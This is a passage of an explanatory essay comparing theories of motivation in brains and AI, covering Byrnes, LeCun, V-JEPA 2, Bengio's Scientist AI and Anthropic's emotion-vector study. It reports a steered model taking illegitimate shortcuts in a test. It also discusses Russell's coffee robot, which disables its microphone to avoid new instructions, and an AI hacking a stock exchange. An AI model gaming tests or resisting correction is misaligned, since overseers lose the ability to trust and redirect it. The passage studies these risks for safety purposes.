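The goal of predicting the next token accurately belongs more naturally to the engineers, who adjust a base model until it predicts well, than to the model itself. During training, the model can't do anything to make its predictions come true, and when it later generates text, there is no longer a correct next token to match.

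A better answer is that a system can get a goal later. Reward training on checkable answers pushes a model towards correct solutions, and a user's request tells it which problem to solve. If that counts as having a goal, Sutton's argument applies to base models but not to the models that most people use. If a goal has to come from the system itself, the argument applies to both kinds of model, but also to a very capable employee who only does what the boss asks.

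The remaining disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" means, as it was between Goertzel and Hawkins. Sutton's view is most convincing as a claim about learning, because a learner with a goal can find out what works from its own actions, while a base model depends on people having found out and written it down.

Ma and Narayanan agree that intelligence needs motivation but deny that it needs a body. They argue mainly against the view, which they trace partly to Damasio, that reason grew out of the struggle to keep a body alive. They answer that survival is just a very hard, long-term goal in a changing environment, and that a program with an equally demanding goal in an equally rich digital environment would need as much intelligence. They concede that such environments are difficult to build, so artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies. They also accept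 that a feeling for how physical objects behave may require a body, but they don't think intelligence requires that feeling.

Instead of a body, they require "grounding", which means that the system's symbols and values must refer consistently to something outside the symbols. One of their examples is training on human preferences, because the model learns from people's judgments of which responses are better. But Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, a survey of attempts to give AI emotion-like states, object that a model trained this way learns only which comforting phrases get high ratings, not whether they helped anyone. Its values do come from outside, but they reflect raters' reactions to a text, which may differ from what a person in distress needs.

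Checkable maths answers give a model a consistent standard of better and worse, even though the numbers need not refer to anything in the physical world. This narrow kind of motivation may therefore not require grounding, meaning a connection between symbols and something outside them, unless the checking program itself counts as something outside the symbols.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

A model trained to predict what people write has to keep track of what they feel. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found patterns of activity that correspond to emotion concepts such as desperation. Each pattern, which they call an emotion vector, becomes active when the model reads about a character who shows that emotion.

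The same patterns appear in conversations, according to Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "loving" vector became active before and during Claude's sympathetic reply. Other vectors changed as a user described an increasingly dangerous situation. According to the summary, training pushes models to act like a character with human-like characteristics, so it may be natural for them to develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

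The researchers then changed the patterns directly, which they call steering. If h is the activity in one part of the network and v is the vector for an emotion, the steered activity is

h′ = h + cv

where c sets the strength. A positive c amplifies the emotion concept and a negative one suppresses it. Amplifying desperation raised the rate at which the model took illegitimate shortcuts in a test from 5% to 70%, and suppressing it brought the rate close to zero. Steering with positive emotions also changed which options the model preferred.

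These experiments show that the patterns influence behaviour and don't merely correlate with it. Elliot could describe what a sensible person would feel and do without acting on it, whereas Claude's representations of emotion affect what it does. They serve part of the function of an emotion, because they register what kind of situation the model is in and make some actions more likely.

The emotion vectors don't show that Claude feels anything. A system that predicts text would need such patterns even if it felt nothing, because desperate people in stories and news reports cut corners. Amplifying the concept of desperation should therefore make text about cutting corners more likely, just as amplifying the concept of winter might produce more mentions of snow. The vectors also respond to the emotions of fictional characters, and few people would conclude from this that Claude feels what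 every character feels.

The emotion vectors are concepts learned by the same network that predicts the text, not a separate motivational system, and no independent need keeps them active. An animal's hypothalamus, by contrast, responds to a shortage of salt whether or not the animal has learned anything about salt. Repeating the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5's base model would be useful. If steering toward desperation led to shortcuts there too, prediction alone would have been enough to connect the concept with the behaviour.

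Stanford University's Luo Lab, which studies the brain, considers it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains. The lab thinks the methods are more promising because researchers can inspect every component of a model.

### Reward in training and motivation afterwards

During training, reward changes the connections in a network. When someone uses the finished model, its connections normally stay fixed and it receives no reward, so a right answer affects it no more than a wrong one. The earlier rewards still shape how it behaves, much as a mouse keeps habits it learned through reward after the rewards stop. Saying that a reasoning model "wants reward" because it was rewarded in training confuses these two stages.

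The habits can still do some of what motivation does. On AIME problems, the reward-trained model in Zhang's experiments wrote about 6,500 tokens per response, twice as many as the base model, and much of its advantage came from its choices during the response. So reward training had given it something that sustains thought and directs it towards a correct answer. It still needed a prompt to start, like the patients who sat in silence until a neurologist asked them a question.

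This motivation is also narrower than an animal's. Food loses its value for a rat that is full, but a finished model has no comparable internal state that makes correct answers less valuable after a hundred problems. A user can tell it to aim for something else, but the user supplies that new value, as the experimenters did for the people with the vending machine.

RL-REPLACE resembles Hawkins's tiger story in that one system does most of the reasoning and another occasionally interrupts it. But the interrupting system in RL-REPLACE is a complete language model with as much mathematical knowledge as the one it corrects. The fixed rules for inserting "Wait" were closer to an old brain that can raise an alarm without understanding the problem, and they made the base model perform worse. At least in mathematics, knowing when to interrupt a line of reasoning seems to require much of the same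 knowledge as producing it.

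## AI designs with and without a motivational part

A machine built like the brain in Hawkins's tiger story needs a simple part that can steer a much more complicated one. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed how brains do this, and he expects AI researchers to end up with something similar. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, would have engineers build a machine's drives in as a fixed measure of discomfort. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, would leave drives out and let people supply the questions.

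### A learner and its steering

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, last revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem starts from scratch and takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Early in life, its output might only make the animal twitch. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. When an animal is short of food, for example, this subsystem produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduces fertility and sensitivity to pain.

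Because the cortex learns from scratch, genes can't attach an instinct to it directly. For example, mice run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. A mouse's visual cortex may learn to represent such shapes, but the genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them. Byrnes concludes that the steering subsystem needs its own crude senses, such as vision through the superior colliculus in the midbrain.

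The same kind of learning system can therefore work in very different animals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining status. Byrnes compares this to a learning algorithm that becomes good at chess with one reward and at Go with another.

He agrees with Hawkins that the learning side provides most of what people call intelligence. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in certain parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. These figures suggest that flexible behaviour takes a lot of learning tissue, but they don't show how much steering an intelligent animal needs.

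### From a thought to a slice of cake

Byrnes illustrates the theory with prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake he once ate and would like to eat again. No circuit in his hypothalamus represents this cake, yet thinking of it can lead him to order one.

Suppose he thinks of phoning the bakery. His cortex produces the thought, within the limits of what he knows and can see. Learned circuits that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, then respond to it. Each predicts one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for a sweet taste, for salivation or for overall valence. The fixed circuits combine these predictions with information about the state of his body and set the actual valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists, leads to further thoughts and can start a movement, such as picking up the phone. If it is negative, the cortex drops the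 thought and produces another.

The predictors learned about the cake from his first bite. Signals from his tongue went both to the cortex and to the brainstem, where fixed circuits reacted strongly to the taste. The predictors had forecast a weaker reaction, so they corrected themselves, using as inputs whatever concepts were active in the cortex at the time. In a simple version, a predictor adds up weighted inputs and adjusts the weights after each error:

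guess = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

Δwᵢ = α(g − guess)cᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if a concept is active and 0 if it isn't, wᵢ is the weight of that concept, g is the signal that the fixed circuits actually produce, and α is the learning rate. Suppose that α is 0.5, that all weights start at 0, and that the first cake happens to come on a Tuesday. The table follows only the weights for "cake" and "Tuesday":

| Occasion | Guess | Actual signal | Weight for "cake" afterwards | Weight for "Tuesday" afterwards |
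|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake on a Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A Tuesday without cake | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Cake on a Friday | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With more experience, the predictor comes to rely on the cake and stops using the day. The brainstem receives a forecast of sweetness, which its circuits can use even though the brainstem still contains no concept of cake. That forecast now rises whenever the cortex represents the cake. Temporal-difference learning then passes value back to thoughts that tend to come earlier, such as planning to get some cake.

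The fixed circuits set the final valence, so they can override the learned guess. This would explain why a rat that runs short of sodium for the first time immediately values a cue for strong salt. Its learned guess about the cue is still negative, but another predictor forecasts the taste of salt, and the fixed circuits respond to that forecast differently when the body lacks sodium. The same mechanism can also be unhelpful, since someone who feels sick may find it unpleasant to order a cake for next week, even though they know they will have recovered by then.

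Byrnes thinks animals often compare options one after another, because the cortex can't hold two complicated thoughts at once. Johnson and Redish reported in 2007 that when a rat is at a fork in a maze, activity in its hippocampus represents first one path and then the other. On Byrnes's account, if the rat turns left, it is because the thought of going left got a higher valence than the thought it replaced.

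Cake is an easy case because the prediction can be checked against signals from the tongue. In an essay on Byrnes's theory for the magazine Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers a harder case, the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The steering subsystem has no concept of a scientist or of admiration, and no sense organ registers the loss of someone's respect, so some innate reaction has to start the learning. For laughter, Byrnes suggests that this reaction comes from circuits in the hypothalamus that respond to slight signs of danger when the animal is otherwise safe, as when someone tickles a baby. The learned predictors later extend the response to jokes and awkward moments. Shame would need a similar innate reaction, but Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how the brain implements such social instincts.

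Byrnes thinks that learning to predict sensory input doesn't fundamentally depend on the steering subsystem, because the next input shows whether the prediction was right. But the steering subsystem still affects this learning indirectly, for instance by making a person want to study a subject. So in his design, prediction forms the world model, and motivation plays a large part in selecting what goes into it.

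### Evidence and doubts

Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types. Byrnes's theory predicts something like this, because a general learner can be built by repeating the same few parts many times, while a collection of instincts needs many special circuits. But these regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types even if the theory were wrong.

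Other experiments link the hypothalamus to social drives. Catherine Dulac's laboratory identified neurons there that help make isolation unpleasant for mice and increase their contact with others once it ends. David Anderson's laboratory found a circuit that combines a mouse's internal state with social contact to control mating. These results support the idea that social drives begin below the cortex, but the experiments didn't test whether learned predictors connect those drives to abstract concepts.

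Songbirds provide evidence more relevant to that question. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to or further from the remembered song. The reward depends on something the bird learned, which its genes couldn't have specified. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different compartments of the fly's centre for associative learning. This fits Byrnes's claim that a brain trains many predictors with many signals, though it doesn't show that mammals have hundreds.

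Marblestone finds the theory promising but says its details are far from validated. Byrnes hasn't fully worked out where the predictors are or how particular social instincts operate, and Marblestone thinks that testing his ideas without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". Marblestone also points out that the theory may be of little use for AI safety if large language models are enough for general intelligence, though Byrnes expects they won't be.

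### Drives that intelligence might need

Engineers who copied the learning subsystem would not have to copy every human drive. Byrnes thinks a general intelligence would probably need curiosity, at least early in training. A system that knows nothing can't work out that exploring is useful, so it needs a built-in drive to explore. Once it knows more, it could look for new information to serve another goal, such as inventing a better solar cell, and the engineers could probably switch off its built-in curiosity.

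Byrnes imagines that a machine driven only by curiosity might find ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people altogether. He therefore suggests adding a drive to pay attention to certain things, such as people, language or technology. Babies seem to be born with a tendency to attend to faces and speech. A program that detected speech without understanding it could give a machine a similar drive.

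A crude initial bias can help a learner acquire more complex abilities. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a model in which an infant starts with a detector for events where one thing makes another move. The thing that causes the movement is often a hand, so the infant can learn to recognise hands. If it can also detect faces and assumes that people tend to look at their hands, it can learn to tell where someone is looking. That helps it attend to the same things as its parents.

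Byrnes is unsure whether either drive is essential. He also suggests that steering signals may help set up the learner, for example by determining which parts of it receive reward. But he is confident that human social instincts such as love, guilt and a sense of fairness are not essential, and he classes hunger, pain, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders the same way.

Byrnes's evidence is that people with very different social instincts can have general intelligence. He mentions sociopaths who carry out elaborate plans, people with autism or schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions. These examples show fairly well that intelligence doesn't depend on one particular set of social instincts. They are weaker evidence that a mind could develop without any, since all these people have some. Byrnes himself notes that the sociopaths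 he has known were more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys, and they may have learned a good deal from this interest.

### Someone has to write the Judge

In his 2021 review of *A Thousand Brains*, Byrnes accepts Hawkins's map argument for a cortex by itself, which might well do nothing dangerous. But nobody plans to build only a cortex. Hawkins wants robots that will build on Mars, so someone has to write the part that rates their plans. Byrnes calls this part the Judge and points out that the book doesn't explain what its code should contain.

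The Judge would probably have to be simple. Byrnes argues that if it understood the world as well as the learner did, it would need motives of its own, and the engineers would face their original problem again. But a simple Judge can't understand most of the plans it has to rate. A Mars colony needs a machine to make oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant. If the lubricant runs out, the robot has to think of ways to get more, and the Judge has to favour the useful ideas without having any concept of lubricant.

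Byrnes proposes passing value backwards, as with the cake. When a plan connects the oxygen machine to the colony, the Judge stores the learner's pattern for "oxygen machine" as good, and later does the same for the gear and the lubricant. However, this works only if the Judge already rates the colony as good, and nobody knows how to write that in code. The stored values can also differ from those the Judge would assign given the real results. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, whose old brain supplies him with motives, but who devotes part of his book to how the neocortex can thwart it.

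An easily measured goal can be just as troublesome. A company's managers might have an AI maximise the share price, which could work well until the AI learned to hack the stock exchange. Byrnes expects programmers to choose such goals because they are obvious, easy to code and effective while the machine isn't very capable.

Even a harmless goal can make a machine resist new instructions. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot has the single goal of fetching coffee. Suppose its Judge gives a plan a score of 1 if it ends with coffee and 0 if it doesn't. The robot sees its owner approaching and predicts that she will ask for tea instead. Listening to her would lead it to fetch tea, which scores 0. Switching off its microphone would let it fetch coffee, which scores 1, so it does that, although nobody gave it a drive to disobey.

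Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine that accepts one request and ignores all later ones. In Russell's example, the disobedience follows from the robot's goal and its ability to predict, without anyone designing it in. Hawkins also doubts that a machine could gain enough control over the world to stop people from switching it off. This reply is stronger, but it depends on what the machine can do and what people connect it to.

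A better goal would be to do whatever the owner currently wants. Byrnes agrees, but a simple Judge cannot represent what an owner wants. A commenter on his review suggested using a neural network trained to recognise good plans, which would need no motives of its own. Byrnes was open to this but asked what examples the engineers would train it on. The reward models that companies train on people's preferences are a partial answer, since they can rate responses to requests their programmers didn't anticipate. But they learn what raters approve of, and a capable machine might find bad plans that look good to raters.

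### LeCun's fixed cost

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a machine whose own objectives, rather than external rewards, drive its behaviour. He observes that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while a program may need thousands of trials to learn that taking a bend too fast has a bad outcome. He thinks the teenager learns faster because people learn how objects behave as babies, mostly by watching, long before they need to use this knowledge. His machine would likewise learn a world model largely by prediction.

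The world model takes the current state s[t] and a possible action a[t], and predicts the next state:

s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

A separate module gives every state a cost, which LeCun describes as the machine's level of discomfort:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Engineers write the intrinsic cost (IC), and the machine can't change it by learning. It could include penalties for low battery, overheating or too much force on a joint, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds breaches of "hard-coded behavioral constraints". The critic (TC) learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so it works like a value function with the sign reversed. Both are weighted sums of separate terms, and another module, the configurator, adjusts the weights to suit the task.

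To make a plan, the machine proposes a sequence of actions, uses the world model to predict the states that would follow, and adds up their costs. It then changes the actions to reduce the total. It can calculate how a small change in an action would affect the total, so it doesn't have to try changes at random. Once it finds a plan whose total cost is low enough, it carries out only the first action or two, observes the result and plans again.

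Suppose a household robot is running out of power. The cost of a low battery starts at 4 and rises by 1 at each step until the robot reaches its charger, where it drops to 0. The direct route crosses a wet floor, where the robot would fall at the second step at an extra cost of 8. The route over the carpet is dry but takes one step longer:

| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
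| Stay put | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 22 |
| Cross the wet floor | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Go round on the carpet | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 15 |

The robot takes the detour over the carpet. If the configurator halved the weight on falls, the direct route would have a cost of only 13, and the robot would take it even though its predictions, including the fall, were the same. Similarly, the animal at the fork would choose differently if food and shock swapped values.

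The critic matters when the robot can't plan far enough ahead. Over two steps, staying put and taking the carpet both have a total cost of 9, so comparing them gives no reason to set off. A good critic would estimate a further cost of 13 after staying put, but only 6 after starting across the carpet. The critic learns to make such estimates by retrieving past states and the intrinsic costs that followed them from memory, and reducing the squared difference between its prediction and the actual cost.

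Planning is slow, and LeCun's machine has a single world model that it can apply to only one complicated task at a time. So it can train a faster module to imitate the actions that planning produced, and use that module when the same task comes up again. This resembles the way a mouse's rewarded choices turn into habits.

LeCun also wants motivation to help the machine learn. The quality of a world model is limited by the variety of situations it has learned from, so he suggests that the intrinsic cost could include curiosity. He also mentions a drive to seek human company and an aversion to people's pain. He keeps the intrinsic cost fixed to prevent the machine from drifting towards bad behaviour.

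The fixed cost still needs a way to detect what it evaluates. An engineer can connect one term directly to a battery gauge, but no gauge measures human pain. A term for pain would have to rely on signs of it in the machine's description of the world, which the machine learns and may revise. If the description changed and the formula didn't, the term might begin to track something other than pain. Byrnes's learned predictors address this problem because they keep correcting themselves as the concepts change. LeCun also compares the fixed cost to the amygdala, whereas Byrnes counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem.

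### A goal in a photograph

LeCun's proposed world model predicts an abstract description of the next image, which can leave out details that are irrelevant or impossible to forecast. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, set out the theory behind the building block of his design, the hierarchical joint embedding predictive architecture. LeCun was then at Meta. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*.

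In 2025, Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model based on some of these ideas. Meta's researchers first trained it on more than a million hours of video, hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict an abstract description of what was missing. They then used about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to train a version that predicts the effects of an arm's movements. Neither stage used a reward for completing a task.

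To use the model, a person provides a photograph of the result they want, such as a cup in a new position. The program turns the photograph into the same kind of description, z_goal, and looks for movements that make this distance as small as possible:

cost = |z_predicted − z_goal|

The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes another picture, and the program plans again. Arms using this method picked up and put down objects in laboratories where the researchers had collected no training data. For these longer tasks, the researchers also supplied photographs of intermediate stages.

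V-JEPA 2 is good evidence that a model can learn by prediction and later guide action towards a goal it never trained on. It also shows that a designer needs to add little to make this work. The planner has no hunger, curiosity or critic, and simply looks for actions that reduce the distance between the predicted outcome and a photograph of the goal. Given a different photograph, the same model would move the cup somewhere else.

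A photograph is a poor substitute for a set of values, though. It shows how things should look at the end, but not what the arm should avoid on the way or which differences matter. A cup with a crack on the side facing away from the camera would match the photograph. The intermediate photographs also partly served as a critic, because they broke a long task into steps for which simple distance was a good enough guide.

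### An AI that only explains and predicts

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They want its understanding of the world to make it useful and its lack of goals to make it safe. Its world model would produce theories that explain the available data, with a probability for each, and its inference machine would use these theories to answer questions.

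Suppose a doctor asks how likely a patient is to recover within a week on a new drug. The system gives a probability of 60% to the theory that the drug works, in which case the patient has a 90% chance of recovering in time. The rival theory, that the drug does nothing, has a probability of 40% and gives the patient a 50% chance. The inference machine weights the two predictions by the probability of each theory:

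P(recovery) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

A base model might answer the same question with what people usually write about the drug. Scientist AI is supposed to treat people's statements as evidence to explain. A hundred enthusiastic reviews might mean that the drug works or that the manufacturer paid for them, and a good theory would have to allow for both.

The world model can't list every theory, so it needs a way to search for them. Bengio's research group has developed generative flow networks, which learn to produce candidates in proportion to a score. A theory's score could combine its plausibility before the data with how well it fits the data. If one theory scores 3 and another scores 1, the trained network should produce the first three times as often. A program that maximised the score would produce only the first, making that theory look far more certain than it is.

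This score is a reward in the technical sense, but it rates theories rather than outcomes in the world. It partly answers Byrnes's worry about self-fulfilling predictions, because it gives the system a basis for favoring some lines of thought over others. However, a habit such as trying a simpler case might lead to a better theory only hours later, so to reward the habit, the system would have to credit steps it took much earlier.

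The 2025 paper describes a research plan, so when Bengio proposed the idea it was still an open question whether an AI of this kind could match the abilities of systems that act and learn from the results. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop it.

### Which questions deserve an answer

A system without goals has no reason to prefer one question to another. It could calculate how much it expects to learn from an experiment, but that isn't enough to rank experiments by importance. Suppose it assigns a 50% chance to a vaccine causing a dangerous reaction and a 50% chance to the number of pebbles in a driveway being odd. Settling either question would provide the same amount of information, ln 2 (about 0.69) nats.

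Bengio's defenders can reply that people would choose the question. If they ask about the vaccine, the system can rank experiments by how much each would reveal about it, and counting pebbles would score 0. This division of labour is reasonable, and much human research works the same way, with a funder choosing the problem and scientists choosing the methods.

The reply works less well for a long project, where the system would have to make thousands of small decisions about what to try next and when to give up, because people couldn't make them all. It could get quite far by ranking its options by how much information each would give about the vaccine. But it would then be working persistently towards a result that someone had chosen, which is much of what motivation does. It might also ignore an unexpected discovery about another disease because nobody had asked about it. The professor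 who lost his drive was similarly limited, since he answered questions well but didn't raise any.

### Wrapping a predictor in an agent

Someone could also turn a system without goals into an agent. A short program could repeatedly query Scientist AI for the action most likely to increase a company's profits, carry out that action and report the result back. The whole system would then pursue profit, even though the predictor itself would still have no goals. Meta's researchers did something similar on a small scale when they added a planning procedure to V-JEPA 2.

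A defender can reply that this would at least be a deliberate step. Whoever wrote the program would have to state the goal, and other people could read it. An agent that has learned from rewards may have acquired goals that nobody chose or can easily find. The distinction helps an honest developer who wants to know what a system is for, but it wouldn't stop someone with bad intentions and a copy of the predictor.

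Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI to restrain other AIs. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a filter would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. People would have to define harm and choose the limit, so this arrangement includes a small motivational part that can only forbid actions.

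This proposal challenges Byrnes's argument that a Judge that understands the world would need motives of its own. Scientist AI would understand what a lubricant is and what the owner of the coffee robot wants, and it would give the filter that knowledge without preferring any outcome. If such a system can be knowledgeable without having goals, the Judge doesn't have to be simple. Byrnes doubts that it can. He was once enthusiastic about AI that learns only by prediction and answers questions, but he came to think that it would be less safe than he had assumed and that, without reward, it would be too weak at hard problems.

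Another of his reasons is about what people want rather than how minds work. They want robots that do things for them, and he doesn't think they would settle for a machine that only answers questions unless they had very strong proof that the alternative would end in catastrophe.
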